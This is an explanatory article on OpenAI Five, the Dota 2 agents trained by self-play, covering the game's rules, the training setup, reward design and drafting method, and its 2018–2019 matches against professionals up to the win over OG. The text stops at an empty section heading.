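# OpenAI Five's public games with and against human Dota 2 players

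## What was OpenAI Five, and what happened in April 2019?

OpenAI Five was a team of five neural-network agents that played the video game Dota 2. The research company OpenAI trained them from June 2018 to April 2019 by having them play against copies of themselves. On April 13, 2019, they beat OG, the reigning world champions, on stage, and at the same event they also played on teams with humans. From April 18 to 21, anyone who registered could play against them or alongside them online. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019), the project's technical paper, describes the win over OG as the first by an AI system against the world champions of an esport.

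### How Dota 2 works

The American company Valve released Dota 2 in 2013. Two teams of five play on a square map, with their bases in opposite corners. Each player controls a hero, a character with unique abilities. A team wins by destroying the Ancient, the main building in the other team's base. A game usually lasts about 45 minutes.

The two bases are connected by three paths called lanes, which are lined with defensive towers. Each base regularly sends out creeps, small computer-controlled units that march down the lanes and attack any enemy they meet. Creeps are the main source of income. The hero who lands the killing blow on an enemy creep gets gold, which buys items that make the hero stronger. Heroes also gain experience, which unlocks and improves their abilities. Killing enemy heroes and destroying buildings also earns gold, so a team that is ahead tends to get further ahead. A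 hero who dies reappears at base after a delay, but a player with enough gold can pay for an immediate return, called a "buyback".

A team sees only the parts of the map near its own units and buildings, and fog covers the rest. Players place items called wards to reveal the area around them, and they use the fog to ambush lone enemies. The fog also hides Roshan, a powerful monster hostile to both teams. The team that kills it gets an item that revives its holder once. Fights between all ten heroes decide many games, but a team that expects to lose them can split-push instead, which means its heroes attack buildings in separate lanes and retreat whenever the enemy comes in force.

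Before the game starts, the teams take turns choosing heroes in the draft. No two players can have the same hero. Some heroes work well together and some are strong against particular opponents, so a team can start the game at a disadvantage because of its draft.

The usual measure of a player's skill is the matchmaking rating, or MMR. In its first post on the system, OpenAI (2018) placed a rating of 2,500 at the 46th percentile of players, 4,200 at the 93rd and 5,500 at the 99th. Synced's *OpenAI’s Long Pursuit of Dota 2 Mastery* (2018) reported that the professionals OpenAI Five played against that August had ratings of 7,000 to 8,000.

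Dota 2 is hard for a computer in ways that chess and Go are not. Chess and Go players can see the whole board, while a Dota 2 agent has only partial information and must guess what the other team is doing in the fog. The game runs at 30 frames a second, and OpenAI Five acted on every fourth frame, making about 20,000 decisions in a game. Berner and colleagues give 80 moves for a typical game of chess and 150 for Go. At each decision, OpenAI Five had between 8,000 and 80,000 actions to choose from, depending on the hero, compared with around 35 for a chess player.

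### What kind of program it was

OpenAI trained the agents with reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error. Each agent has a policy, a function that takes everything the agent has observed so far and gives a probability for each possible next action. The agent acts and receives a numerical reward based on the results, and the training procedure adjusts the policy so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. OpenAI used self-play, in which an agent's teammates and opponents are current or past copies of itself, so the opposition improves as the agent does and no human has to take part.

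Five copies of one policy controlled the five heroes and could not send each other messages. They received the game state as about 16,000 numbers rather than as screen images, covering what a human player could have found out by looking and clicking around. A few decisions, including the order in which heroes bought items, were made by hand-written rules that the project called scripted logic.

By June 2018, OpenAI was describing a five-player system that used no human data and started from random behaviour. The company could have started from human play instead. In *More on Dota 2* (2017), it reported that it had collected recordings of 5.8 million expert games, and it called imitating such games a well-established starting point for the full five-a-side version. Some human knowledge entered the system through the scripted logic and the choice of what to reward, but the policy never learned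 from human teammates or opponents.

### The game as OpenAI Five played it

The games of April 2019 had two restrictions that ordinary Dota 2 does not. Players could choose from only 17 of the 117 heroes then in the game, and they could not use the Illusion Rune (runes are pick-ups that appear on the map) or the items Helm of the Dominator, Manta Style and Necronomicon, which let one player temporarily control several units. Berner and colleagues explain that they wanted to avoid the technical complexity of having an agent control several units.

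The list of restrictions had once been much longer. In June 2018 the game had only five heroes and no wards or Roshan, and many Dota players told OpenAI that this was a different game. By August the company had restored wards and Roshan and raised the number of heroes to 18, but it still made a large concession by giving each hero its own invulnerable courier, a unit that carries items from the shop. In the normal game, a team had a single courier that could die. The private couriers brought a steady supply of healing, so OpenAI Five's heroes could keep attacking when they would otherwise have had to go home. OpenAI switched to the normal courier a few days before its matches at The International, the annual world championship, in August 2018. Over the following autumn it added two items that the agents had lacked, the Bottle and the Divine Rapier, and let the policy control buybacks.

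The hero pool was the one thing that did not grow. nadipity, a member of the OpenAI team who hosted a question session on Reddit during the public games, wrote that the developers had started with heroes they thought easiest to learn, such as those that attack from a distance and have straightforward abilities. Later they tried to widen the choice. OpenAI (2019) reported several weeks of training with pools of up to 25 heroes. The new ones reached an MMR of about 5,000, roughly the 95th percentile, and were still improving, but too slowly to be at professional level in time for April. The pool even shrank by one, because a game update had changed the abilities of the hero Lich so much that OpenAI dropped him. (Some press reports from that month still give the older figure of 18.)

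A player in the Reddit session argued that OpenAI had mastered only a small part of Dota 2 and should not treat the competitive problem as finished, because 17 heroes allow 6,188 different teams of five, while 117 allow about 168 million. Another replied that the system could clearly learn any hero given time, and that learning the rest would teach researchers little. The slow progress of the 25-hero experiment gives the first player's argument some support, though OpenAI thought the obstacles were solvable and had not yet investigated their cause.

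The small pool also made the draft easier to compute. With 17 heroes, there are about 4.9 million possible match-ups between two teams, few enough for a program to score every one in advance. Irpan (2019), a machine-learning researcher who wrote about the match the day after, pointed out that this would not work with the full list of heroes, and a program would have to learn how to draft. He also regretted that strategies learned in the small pool might not carry over to the full game, which limits what human players can learn from them. Because both teams drew on the same 17 heroes, a human team could not surprise the agents by picking one of the other hundred.

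### From 2016 to December 2019

The project began in the winter of 2016, when a group under Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief technology officer, started looking for a game to test its methods against skilled humans. According to Synced, they chose Dota 2 partly because it ran on Linux and had an interface that let other programs play. Their first bot followed hand-written rules and could beat amateurs, but they saw no way to reach professional level by scripting. The first results from reinforcement learning came in March 2017, on a toy task in which one hero had to wear down another while keeping its distance. That agent struggled against humans. Jonathan Raiman, one of the researchers, told Synced that people tended to act differently from what happened in training.

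On 11 August 2017, at The International in Seattle, an OpenAI bot beat the former world champion Danil "Dendi" Ishutin at one-on-one Dota 2. OpenAI presented the five-player system on 25 June 2018, after it had started to beat amateur teams, and on 30 June began the training run that produced the agents of April 2019. On 5 August 2018, at OpenAI's Benchmark event in San Francisco, the system won two games out of three against a team of mostly former professionals (OpenAI, 2018). It then played professionals in Vancouver, losing to the Brazilian team paiN Gaming on 22 August and to a team of Chinese stars on 23 August, according to OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018).

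Training continued for almost eight more months. At the OpenAI Five Finals on 13 April 2019, the agents beat OG 2–0, and in a further game humans and agents played together on both teams. The Arena, which opened the games to the public, ran from 18 to 21 April. OpenAI Five won 99.4% of its 7,257 competitive games, and OpenAI counted another 35,466 games in the cooperative mode, according to Player.One. OpenAI ended the training run on 22 April and kept Dota 2 only as a setting for further research. It published the technical paper by Berner and colleagues on 13 December 2019.

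### What OpenAI wanted to find out

The Finals were a demonstration. OpenAI announced that it would show aspects of the system that illustrated how humans and AI would interact in the future, and it hoped the event would help people understand how much AI had progressed. The Arena also had a research purpose. Two days after the Finals, OpenAI said the public games would help determine "to what extent OpenAI Five is exploitable or can otherwise be reliably beaten".

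Even a very strong team will lose a few games out of thousands, so one loss is little evidence that it can be beaten reliably. An exploit is a strategy that beats an agent repeatedly by using a fixed weakness in its play. Berner and colleagues did not think the match against OG could rule exploits out, because machine-learning systems often behave poorly in unfamiliar situations, and two games against one team, however good, cover few situations.

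OpenAI had seen this happen with its earlier bot. In August 2017 Sumail, then the leading one-against-one player, lost to it six times and called it unbeatable. That same week OpenAI let visitors at The International try to beat it any way they liked. They played more than 1,000 games, and several tricks worked. In one, the player lured each new wave of enemy creeps into chasing him around the map until dozens were following him, while the bot's tower wore away. OpenAI thought it could train the one-against-one bot out of such weaknesses one at a time, but wrote that the five-a-side game would need a system that could cope with strange situations it had never seen.

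In April 2019, nobody knew whether OpenAI Five was such a system. Irpan expected somebody to find a simple trick it could not handle, and he expected the number of people trying to matter more than their skill. In GamesBeat's *OpenAI’s Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches*, Brockman later described the Arena similarly, as a test with "the entire Internet trying to break it".

OpenAI's interest in human teammates came later and was vaguer. It considered a cooperative match for The International in 2018 but dropped the idea because it assumed the agents would need special training. When it did put humans and agents on one team, without any such training, it was "very surprised" at how well this worked. Researchers now call this zero-shot coordination, which means working with a partner one has never trained with, without further training. OpenAI saw the mixed teams as an example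 of AI systems working with people and adding to what they can do, and it opened the Arena's cooperative mode so that anyone could try. Success in the competitive mode could be measured by games won and lost, but OpenAI did not say what would count as success in the cooperative mode.

The games of April 2019 thus raise the questions of how agents that had trained only with and against copies of themselves handled human opponents, who could try things no copy would have tried, and how they handled human teammates, whom they now depended on and who did not play as a copy would.

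## Whom did OpenAI Five play with and against in training?

OpenAI Five learned Dota 2 entirely by playing itself. In every training game, the current version of one network controlled all five heroes on the learning team. That version also controlled the opposing team in 80% of games, and an older version did in the other 20%. Humans played test matches against the agents, and OpenAI sometimes changed the system after a loss, but no human played in the training games.

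### One network, five copies

The final network had 158,502,815 parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. About 84% of them belonged to an LSTM (long short-term memory), a type of network that can use earlier information because it carries an internal state from one moment to the next. At each decision, the network updated this state, and the program drew one action at random according to the policy's probabilities. The network also used the state to estimate how much reward was still to come, and the training procedure compared results with that estimate.

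The five copies of the network that controlled the heroes had identical parameters, but each kept its own internal state. Teammates in Dota 2 share their view of the map, so all five copies received nearly the same observations. An extra input indicated which hero each copy controlled, and only a few other inputs differed, such as the distance from the hero to each unit and the hero's previous action. An early step in the network also pooled part of this information across the five heroes.

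Raiman, Zhang and Wolski (2019), in *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five*, trained small additional networks on the agents' internal state to predict later events, such as which enemy building a hero would help to destroy. They found evidence of plans 30 to 90 seconds before the agents carried them out. Berner and colleagues applied the same kind of prediction to the first game against OG. For several buildings, the predictions from all five copies' states were that their heroes would join the attack, and all five did.

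The heroes could attack together without exchanging messages partly because they were controlled by copies with the same parameters and almost the same inputs, which could choose the same target independently. Every teammate in training was such a copy, so the policy never had to work with a partner who would have chosen differently in the same situation.

### How the training games ran

At its largest, the system used more than 170,000 processor cores to run games in parallel, each at about half normal speed. After every 256 decisions, or 34 seconds of play, the machines running a game sent a record of the agents' observations, actions and rewards to a second group of machines. This group, with up to 1,536 graphics processors, used the records to adjust the parameters.

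OpenAI Five was trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which makes an action more likely if the results were better than the network predicted and less likely if they were worse, while limiting how much the policy can change at once. After every 32 adjustments, about once a minute, the system published a new version of the network and the games in progress switched to it, so the "current version" changed many times during a game. OpenAI originally let each game finish before learning from it. By then the data could be several hours old, and Berner and colleagues report that the resulting adjustments were often useless or harmful.

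By April 2019 the agents had played about 45,000 years of Dota 2 over ten months. OpenAI gives the average as 250 years a day, which matches the total only over the 180 days on which training ran. Restarts and returns to earlier versions took up the rest of the ten months. At 45 minutes a game, 45,000 years is more than 500 million games.

According to OpenAI's description from June 2018, the heroes walked aimlessly around the map in the first of these games. After several hours of training they were collecting gold in the lanes and fighting over the middle of the map, and after several days they consistently used basic human strategies, such as moving heroes between lanes to gain an advantage. Later, all five heroes attacked together. Evenly matched opponents make this kind of improvement easier, because a beginner who only faced experts would lose every game and get little indication of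 which actions had helped.

Self-play also means that a change to the policy affects everyone in the game at once. When OpenAI gave the policy control over buybacks, the policy at first used them worse than the hand-written rule had. Because every ally and enemy made the same mistakes, the agents adapted their wider strategy to games in which heroes regularly misused buybacks, and their overall skill fell. OpenAI therefore introduced such changes gradually, raising the share of training games that used them from 0% to 100%. If the agents' skill dropped along the way, OpenAI went back and raised the share more slowly.

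### The pool of past opponents

An agent that plays only against its latest version can lose skills it no longer needs. For example, if an early version relied on ambushes and later versions gave them up, the current agent could forget how to deal with ambushes and still win half its games against itself. Berner and colleagues call this "strategy collapse", and to prevent it they had OpenAI Five play against past versions in 20% of games.

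Every ten versions, the program added the current one to a pool of past opponents. Each member i of the pool had a quality score q_i, and the program picked it with a probability p_i proportional to e^(q_i), so a higher score meant more games. A new member started with the highest score then in the pool. If a past version beat the current agents, its score stayed the same. If it lost, its score went down:

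q_i ← q_i − 0.01 / (N p_i)

Here N is the number of versions in the pool. When all scores are equal, N p_i is 1, so a defeat lowers the loser's score by 0.01 and makes the program about 1% less likely to pick it, relative to the others. If a version has a tenth of the average chance of selection, its score drops ten times as much per defeat, which offsets its playing a tenth as often. How fast a version's score falls therefore depends on how often it loses when it plays, not on how often the program picks it.

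Old versions stopped appearing as opponents once the current agents could easily beat them. Early in training, when the agents were improving quickly, the program mostly picked recent versions. Once progress slowed, it drew on a much wider range. The run had passed its 220,000th version by April 2019, so with every tenth version added, the pool would have received about 22,000. Whenever OpenAI changed the network or the game, it had to convert all of them without damaging them, or the agents would have been left with permanently weaker opponents.

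The pool contained only earlier versions from one training run, however large it grew. None of them had learned Dota 2 separately, so playing against them could not show whether an outsider might find a strategy that no version had ever used. The program also drew on the pool only for opponents and never put an old version on the same team as the current one. The agents therefore had some protection against forgetting how to face different opponents, but no equivalent protection for playing with different teammates.

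### What earned a reward

The aim was to win, but a single result after about 20,000 decisions gives an agent little information about which of them were good. OpenAI therefore also rewarded events that Dota 2 players generally regard as good and penalised those they regard as bad. Members of the team set the values at the start of the project from their own knowledge of the game and made only minor changes afterwards. The main ones were:

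| Event | Reward | Who receives it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Winning the game | 5 | Every hero on the team |
| Destroying a barracks (a building in the enemy base) | 6 | Every hero on the team |
| Destroying a tower | 2.25 to 4.5, depending on the tower | Every hero on the team |
| Taking the reviving item that Roshan drops | 5 | Every hero on the team |
| Losing the courier | −2 | Every hero on the team |
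| Gaining 100 gold | 0.6 | The hero who gains it |
| Gaining 100 experience | 0.2 | The hero who gains it |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 | The hero who makes the kill |
| Dying | −1 | The hero who dies |

The value for a kill is negative because a kill also brings the hero a lot of gold and experience, which already earned the agents rewards. The deduction kept the total from becoming too large.

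OpenAI adjusted these figures in two ways. One was to multiply every reward except the one for winning or losing by 0.6 for each ten minutes that had passed. After 40 minutes the factor was about 0.13, so a barracks was worth 0.78, while a win was still worth 5. Heroes become much stronger during a game, so its later stages produce far more gold, experience and kills than the opening, and without this adjustment an agent could learn almost nothing about how to play the first ten minutes.

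The other adjustment subtracted the enemy team's average reward from each hero's reward, so one team could gain only at the other's expense. If all ten heroes gain 100 gold, for example, each one earns 0.6 and then loses 0.6. OpenAI explained that the subtraction was meant to stop the agents from finding "positive-sum situations", in which both sides do well. In self-play the same policy usually controlled both teams, so without the subtraction it could have collected reward on both sides by having the teams leave each other alone and gather gold.

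The agents also had to weigh immediate rewards against later ones. In training, a future reward was multiplied by a discount factor, γ, once for each decision before it arrived. Raiman and colleagues give the final value of γ as 1 − 1/6300, at which a reward 14 minutes away counts for about 37% of an immediate one. Earlier in the run, OpenAI used a horizon of one minute instead of 14, and lengthened it as the agents improved.

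The detailed rewards mainly made learning faster. In a small experiment, Berner and colleagues trained agents that received a reward only for winning or losing. These agents reached 155 on TrueSkill, a rating system in which random play scores 0 and a gap of about 8.3 points means that the stronger side wins 80% of games. That was well above the 105 of a bot with hand-written rules but far below the 254 of the version that beat OG. The agents learned much more slowly than those with the full set of rewards and seemed to play the opening less well, but they did learn to coordinate fights late in the game.

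### Team spirit

Rewards for gold, experience and staying alive went to individual heroes. Left like that, they would have encouraged each agent to compete with its own teammates, for example over who got the gold for a kill. OpenAI dealt with this through a setting called team spirit, written τ, which determined how much of each hero's reward the team shared. If ρ_i is the reward that hero i earns individually and ρ̄ is the average over the five heroes on its team, the reward the hero actually receives is:

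r_i = (1 − τ)ρ_i + τρ̄

Each hero receives only its own reward at τ = 0, the average of all five heroes' rewards at τ = 1, and a mix of the two at values in between.

Take a hero who dies, at a cost of 1, so that a teammate can escape with 250 gold, worth 1.5. The other three heroes gain and lose nothing. The team as a whole is 0.5 better off, an average of 0.1 per hero. What each of them receives depends on τ:

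| Team spirit | Hero who dies | Teammate with the gold | Each of the other three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | −1.00 | 1.50 | 0.00 |
| 0.3 | −0.67 | 1.08 | 0.03 |
| 0.8 | −0.12 | 0.38 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The total is 0.5 in every row, but at low values of τ, training makes the sacrifice less likely because the hero who dies gets a negative reward. That hero's reward becomes positive when τ is above about 0.91. At τ = 1, the hero is rewarded for any sacrifice that benefits the team as a whole, no matter which hero gets the gold.

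OpenAI wanted the agents to end up at τ = 1, but it started the main training run at 0.3. (Its June 2018 post, which describes an earlier stage of the project, gives a starting value of 0.) It started low because shared rewards are noisy. At τ = 1, a hero who contributes nothing to a teammate's kill gets as much reward for it as the teammate does, so it takes a great many games to separate the actions that mattered from those that didn't. Early in training, individual rewards give agents clearer feedback on basic skills like fighting.

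Berner and colleagues tested this by training agents from scratch with different values of τ. Agents with τ = 0 learned fastest up to a TrueSkill rating of about 125, but those with τ = 0.5 were ahead by ratings of 150 and 175. The experiment ended there, far below the final agents' level. The researchers expected τ = 1 to be best later in training, since it matches the real objective, but they did not test this.

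A second training run suggests that the final increase of τ to 1 may not have been essential. Between May and July 2019, OpenAI trained a new agent, called Rerun, from scratch on the final version of the game. OpenAI ended the run before raising τ above 0.8, so a hero in the example above would have received a small penalty for the sacrifice. Rerun still won more than 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five. But Rerun also trained without the many changes to rules and settings that OpenAI Five went through, so its success doesn't show which value of τ is better.

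The skill of Rerun's agents declined once they started using the Divine Rapier, an item that falls to the ground when its holder dies and that any ally or enemy can then pick up. When OpenAI repeated the run without the item, the agents kept improving. The original agents, which OpenAI gave the Rapier in November 2018, after τ had reached 1, had shown no such decline. Berner and colleagues suspect that such a valuable item changing hands made rewards too erratic for Rerun to predict.

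OpenAI staff said they could see the effect of team spirit in the agents' play. Quartz's *OpenAI built gaming bots that can work as a team* (2018) reports that the agents initially acted selfishly and stole kills from one another. Brooke Chan, an engineer on the project, said that with more team spirit the agents put more into team fights and saving each other. Greg Brockman said in MIT Technology Review's *A team of AI algorithms just crushed humans* (2018) that coordination "can emerge very naturally out of the incentives". The agents' record supports this for teams of copies. Team spirit rewarded a hero for helping its team, but every team in training consisted of copies of a single policy, so a hero never had to adjust to an unfamiliar partner.

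Early in its work on team spirit, OpenAI also tried to vary how selfishly teammates played. It picked one of four values of τ at random for each game and told the agents which one applied, hoping for "some very selfless games and some very selfish games". It soon decided that this was not helping and stopped.

### Making the games less alike

OpenAI prepared the agents for humans mainly by varying the conditions under which the copies played. The idea came from its one-on-one bot. The March 2017 agent had struggled against humans, but it began to beat them after OpenAI started to randomise properties such as health, speed and starting level during training. When a test player later found a way to beat the bot consistently, OpenAI increased the randomisation, and the player started to lose. These results suggest that randomisation helped, but they did not come from controlled experiments,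 since OpenAI was changing and training the bot in other ways over the same months.

A professional player, Pajkatt, exposed a more specific weakness in August 2017. He lured the bot into a fight and healed himself with a magic wand, an item players do not usually buy so early. The bot usually judged well who would win a fight, but OpenAI noted that it had never played anyone who bought a wand that early. The company added Pajkatt's purchases to the ones used in training.

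Berner and colleagues give three reasons for randomising the five-player games. Some rewards require a long and exact series of actions, which an agent is unlikely to try by chance unless the task is sometimes easier. Agents that always play under identical conditions can also get stuck in a mediocre strategy. Finally, humans use such a wide range of strategies that the agents needed experience of many situations before playing against them. For this last reason, the researchers cite robotics, where engineers train a controller in many different simulations so that it will also work on a physical robot.

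Heroes started each training game with small random changes to their level, gold, experience, armour, movement speed and other attributes. The program chose the heroes on both teams at random, so the agents had to play with varied line-ups, including poor ones. It set Roshan's health anywhere between zero and full, because early agents could not beat Roshan at full health and would otherwise have learned to avoid it permanently.

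Each hero had a standard shopping list, and in training the program randomly removed some items and added others, drawing the additions from statistics on what human players usually buy for that hero. OpenAI had collected millions of expert games, but Berner and colleagues state that this was the only part of the system that relied on data from human games. The researchers note as a drawback that a random list is likely to be worse than the carefully designed standard one, so the agents mostly saw unusual items on weakened opponents. Human players, by contrast, often have a plan for the unusual items they buy.

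At one stage, the agents had learned to keep all five heroes together in one lane and fight whoever came. This brought quick rewards but gave up the gold in the other two lanes. To discourage it, OpenAI assigned each hero a random selection of lanes at the start of a training game and, until a randomly chosen time, subtracted 0.15 from its reward for every second it spent outside them. A later experiment compared training with and without these lane assignments and found little benefit from them.

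The agents' decisions were also partly random, so two copies in the same position could act differently, although they drew from the same probabilities. The training procedure gave a bonus for keeping the probabilities of different actions spread out, which prevented the policy from settling too early on one way of playing. OpenAI reduced this bonus to a tenth of its original size over the run. The randomisation gave the agents a great variety of situations, but every player in them was controlled by the same policy or an earlier version of it.

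### Decisions the agents did not learn

Some parts of the game never became part of this learning, because OpenAI left them to scripted logic. In April 2019 there were four:

- Ability order. As heroes gain experience, players choose which of their abilities to improve. OpenAI Five followed a fixed sequence for each hero, which the program varied slightly in training.
- Item purchases. The script kept each hero supplied with items that are used up, such as healing, until a certain point in the game. It bought everything else in a fixed order.
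- Item swaps. A hero can have six items ready for use and carry up to three more in a backpack. The script kept roughly the most valuable ones ready.
- The courier. A set of rules controlled this unit.

This division came largely from the project's history. The policy first controlled a small set of actions, and OpenAI handed over more over time. Each transfer took engineering work and carried a risk. For example, the agents might quickly learn never to use a new action, even in the rare situations where it would help. After losing at The International in August 2018, OpenAI said that it needed to remove the last scripted logic. It never did. Berner and colleagues explain that the agents became superhuman first, so there was no pressing reason to remove it.

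The scripts also brought in human knowledge. Berner and colleagues thank Michael Cohen, known to Dota 2 players as Tortedelini, for guides and item builds. The rules for buying wards, which benefit the whole team, followed the human custom of leaving this expense to the poorest heroes. To apply this custom, the script used the network's prediction of each hero's wealth rank at the end of the game. The policy could thus influence some purchases indirectly, but in matches against humans, each hero always bought the same set of main items, whatever the opponents did.

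The agents did not learn to draft, because the training program chose their heroes at random. For matches with a draft, OpenAI used the network's estimate of the probability of winning. A separate program looked up this estimate for every possible match-up and, at each turn, picked the hero that would give the team the highest estimated chance of winning if the opponents made their strongest replies.

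These estimates came from self-play, so they reflected how well the agents could use each hero. Earthshaker's estimate was low, for example, contrary to the usual human view. One of Earthshaker's abilities creates a long barrier across the ground, and the agents had trouble with its geometry, so teams with this hero did worse in training. When a human opponent chose Earthshaker, the estimate was still based on how a copy of OpenAI Five would have played the hero.

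## How did it fare against professional teams?

Between August 2018 and April 2019, OpenAI Five played 20 games against current and former professionals. It lost five of the first eight and then won twelve in a row, the last two against OG. Berner and colleagues give these results:

| Date | Opponent | Result for the agents | Game length | Choice of heroes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 August 2018 | Commentators and former professionals | Win, win, loss | 21:38, 24:56, 35:47 | Draft in the first two; audience chose the agents' heroes in the third |
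| 9 August 2018 | Team Secret (private) | Win, loss, loss | 17:00, 48:46, 38:55 | Draft |
| 22 August 2018 | paiN Gaming | Loss | 52:29 | Third party |
| 23 August 2018 | Chinese stars | Loss | 45:44 | Third party |
| 5 October 2018 | Team Lithium (private) | Three wins | 48:57, 48:16, 31:33 | Line-ups from The International in the first two; draft in the third |
| 16 January 2019 | SG Esports (private) | Four wins | 24:29, 25:08, 27:36, 25:30 | Line-ups from The International; draft; same heroes on both teams in the last two |
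| 1 February 2019 | Alliance (private) | Three wins | 17:11, 31:33, 28:16 | Draft in the first two; "reverse" draft in the third |
| 13 April 2019 | OG | Two wins | 38:18, 20:51 | Draft |

OpenAI did not broadcast the private games, so their results rest on its own account. At the Finals it announced 2–0 wins over Lithium, SG Esports and Alliance, as Irpan noted, whereas the later list has three or four wins over each. The announcement probably left out extra games, some of which had unusual rules. (The identical 31:33 against Lithium and Alliance may be a copying error.)

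### August 2018

The first two games of the Benchmark on 5 August were one-sided. PC Gamer's *How the OpenAI Five tore apart a team of Dota 2 pros* reports that ten minutes into the first, the agents had 13 kills to the humans' 4. OpenAI also showed the network's estimate of its chance of winning, which was 95% after the first game's hero draft and 76.2% after the second's. Human observers had thought the line-ups in the first game looked about even. For the third game, the audience deliberately chose a bad combination of heroes for the agents. The estimate was 2.9% before play began and rose to 17% at one point, but the agents lost.

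The line-up is a likelier reason for the loss than the human players' practice, because OpenAI Five's estimated chance of winning was already 2.9% before play began. The players had two games' practice by then, and they told PC Gamer that they had begun to see patterns in which targets the agents attacked first.

Four days later the agents beat Team Secret in 17 minutes and then lost to them twice. All three of the agents' wins that month took less than 25 minutes, and all five losses took more than 35. This pattern fits Berner and colleagues' description of how the agents played at this stage. The agents preferred large early fights to gathering resources for later, so they won quickly if the fights went well but fell behind and had no way to recover if their opponents avoided fighting.

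The opponents at The International were stronger. OpenAI described paiN Gaming as one of the top 18 teams in the world. Its players had won an average of $350,000 each in tournaments, and the Chinese players had won an average of about $1 million each. A third party supplied the line-ups, so the agents could not gain an advantage in the draft. OpenAI thought the agents had a good chance of winning for the first 20 to 35 minutes of each game.

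OpenAI Five played less sensibly when it was losing. The AI researcher Mike Cook commented live on the paiN match, and a Reddit thread collected his comments. He saw one hero use a disabling spell on one small monster and another cast her most important spell with no enemy nearby. The agents also misused an item they had probably seldom seen in training, because it appears only after Roshan's third death. Cook wrote, "The bots are bad at the big decisions," but he called their small decisions "surgical".

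### Twelve wins in a row

OpenAI attributed the change after August to training with eight times as much computing power. In its tests, the April 2019 version won 99.9% of games against the version that had played at The International. The tests used a newer release of Dota 2 that the older version had never trained on, so the figure exaggerates the difference somewhat. Besides training the system for longer, OpenAI had enlarged its network from about 44 million parameters to 157 million three days after the second loss at The International.

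In August the agents had won only after drafting their own heroes. A better draft can't fully explain the later winning run, though, because six of the twelve wins did not depend on the drafting program. In three of these, the teams used the line-ups from The International. In two, against SG Esports, both sides had the same five heroes. In the sixth, the "reverse" game against Alliance, the teams presumably swapped the heroes they had drafted.

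During the OG match, gwern, a writer who ran a Reddit discussion of it, asked whether OpenAI had fixed the agents' long-term strategy or had only made their opening so strong that nobody reached the later stages. OG never pushed the agents far enough to tell. Two games against Lithium lasted more than 48 minutes, though OpenAI had not yet published those results in detail. They show that the agents could at least win a long game against professionals, but not whether they came from behind to do it.

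### How the system chose its heroes

OpenAI added a win predictor to the network in June 2018 to see how it evaluated a game. This extra output turned the network's internal state into a probability of winning. Training it was difficult because the system learned from segments of about 30 seconds, and only the last segment of a game contains the result. For that segment, the target was 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. For each earlier segment, the target was the predictor's own estimate at the end of the segment. Over many games, this spread information about results from the final moments back to the opening.

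At the very start, games differ mainly in which heroes are on each team, so the estimate at that moment measures how strong one line-up is against another. For the Benchmark, OpenAI created an artificial starting state for each of the 11 million match-ups possible with 18 heroes. With the 17-hero pool of April 2019, there were 4.9 million possible match-ups.

The drafting program worked backwards from these complete line-ups, using a method called minimax. Suppose the agents have one pick left and the humans then make the last one. If the agents take hero A, their chance of winning will be 62% or 48%, depending on the humans' reply. If they take hero B, it will be 56% or 54%. The program picks B because it assumes the humans will find their best reply, and 54% is better than 48%. It repeats this calculation one pick earlier at a time to work out the chance of winning at every stage of the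 draft.

That value is the agents' estimated chance of winning if both sides choose perfectly from then on. The program's picks never change the value, since they are always the best by its estimates. An opponent's pick can only leave the value the same or raise it.

In the first game against OG, OpenAI Five's estimate of its chance of winning started at 52.8%. OG's first pick raised it to 65.1%, and their second and third raised it further. It did not change after their last two, which the program rated the best available. The Game Haus' *DOTA 2* (2019) identifies the first pick as Earthshaker and gives slightly different figures, 64.3% after that pick and 67.6% at the end of the draft. It also reports that the program picked instantly. Brooke Chan explained on the broadcast that OpenAI had added the pauses between picks to avoid rushing the human players.

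Choosing Earthshaker thus lowered OG's estimated chance of winning by about 12 percentage points, though the real drop was probably smaller because the agents themselves had trouble with the hero.

### The match against OG

OG had won The International in August 2018 but had done badly since. Rondina reports in *OpenAI Five return to face reigning Dota 2 champions OG* that they had failed to qualify for any of the season's major tournaments, although Anathan "ana" Pham had recently rejoined the team. Irpan found them 11th in one ranking of professional teams the day after the match.

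WIN.gg's *OpenAI Five dominate reigning Dota 2 champions OG, threaten humanity* describes OG's line-up for the first game as an attempt to exploit OpenAI Five's supposed weaknesses, including trouble with ambushes early in the game. OG made the unorthodox choice to put the hero Riki in the middle lane, and used Viper to intercept waves of creeps.

The Register's *OpenAI retires its Dota-2 playing bots after crushing e-sport pros* (2019) reports that the agents made the first kill within ten seconds and announced an 80% chance of winning after a few minutes. At about five minutes OG killed three heroes in quick succession, and the estimate dropped. The game then stayed close. After 18 minutes OG led by 19 kills to 16. OG had just killed another of the agents' heroes and destroyed a tower, and asked for a new estimate.

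Within a minute, the agents killed three of OG's heroes in a row, gathered in the middle lane and announced that their chance of winning was above 95%. This puzzled the commentators and the players. Less than two minutes later, the agents had destroyed two more towers and both barracks in that lane. OG held out until 38:18.

Johan "N0tail" Sundstein of OG said afterwards, "I thought we had game one for sure." His teammate Jesse "JerAx" Vainikka, in LiquidDota's *Jerax Interviewed after playing OpenAI*, disputed the 95% estimate. He thought it described the agents playing against themselves, and that a human team's chances were significantly higher. The predictor's training supports his view, because it learned only from the results of self-play. Berner and colleagues later had the separately trained Rerun agents estimate the chances in the same game, and their estimates converged on the original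 ones as training went on. This makes it less likely that the original estimates were a quirk of one training run, but Rerun had also learned only from games against itself.

The second game was shorter, although the draft had gone better for OG. According to gwern, the agents' estimated chance of winning after the draft was about 60%, compared with 70% in the first game. OG lost several towers within about ten minutes and their first barracks at 17 minutes, and conceded soon afterwards.

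In a press report, *Watch pro Dota 2 players take on an AI team*, James wrote that the agents won the first two games against OG and lost a third. Berner and colleagues list only two games, and OpenAI's announcement two days after the match also gives the result as 2–0. James may have been thinking of the Benchmark, where the agents lost the third game.

### How the agents played

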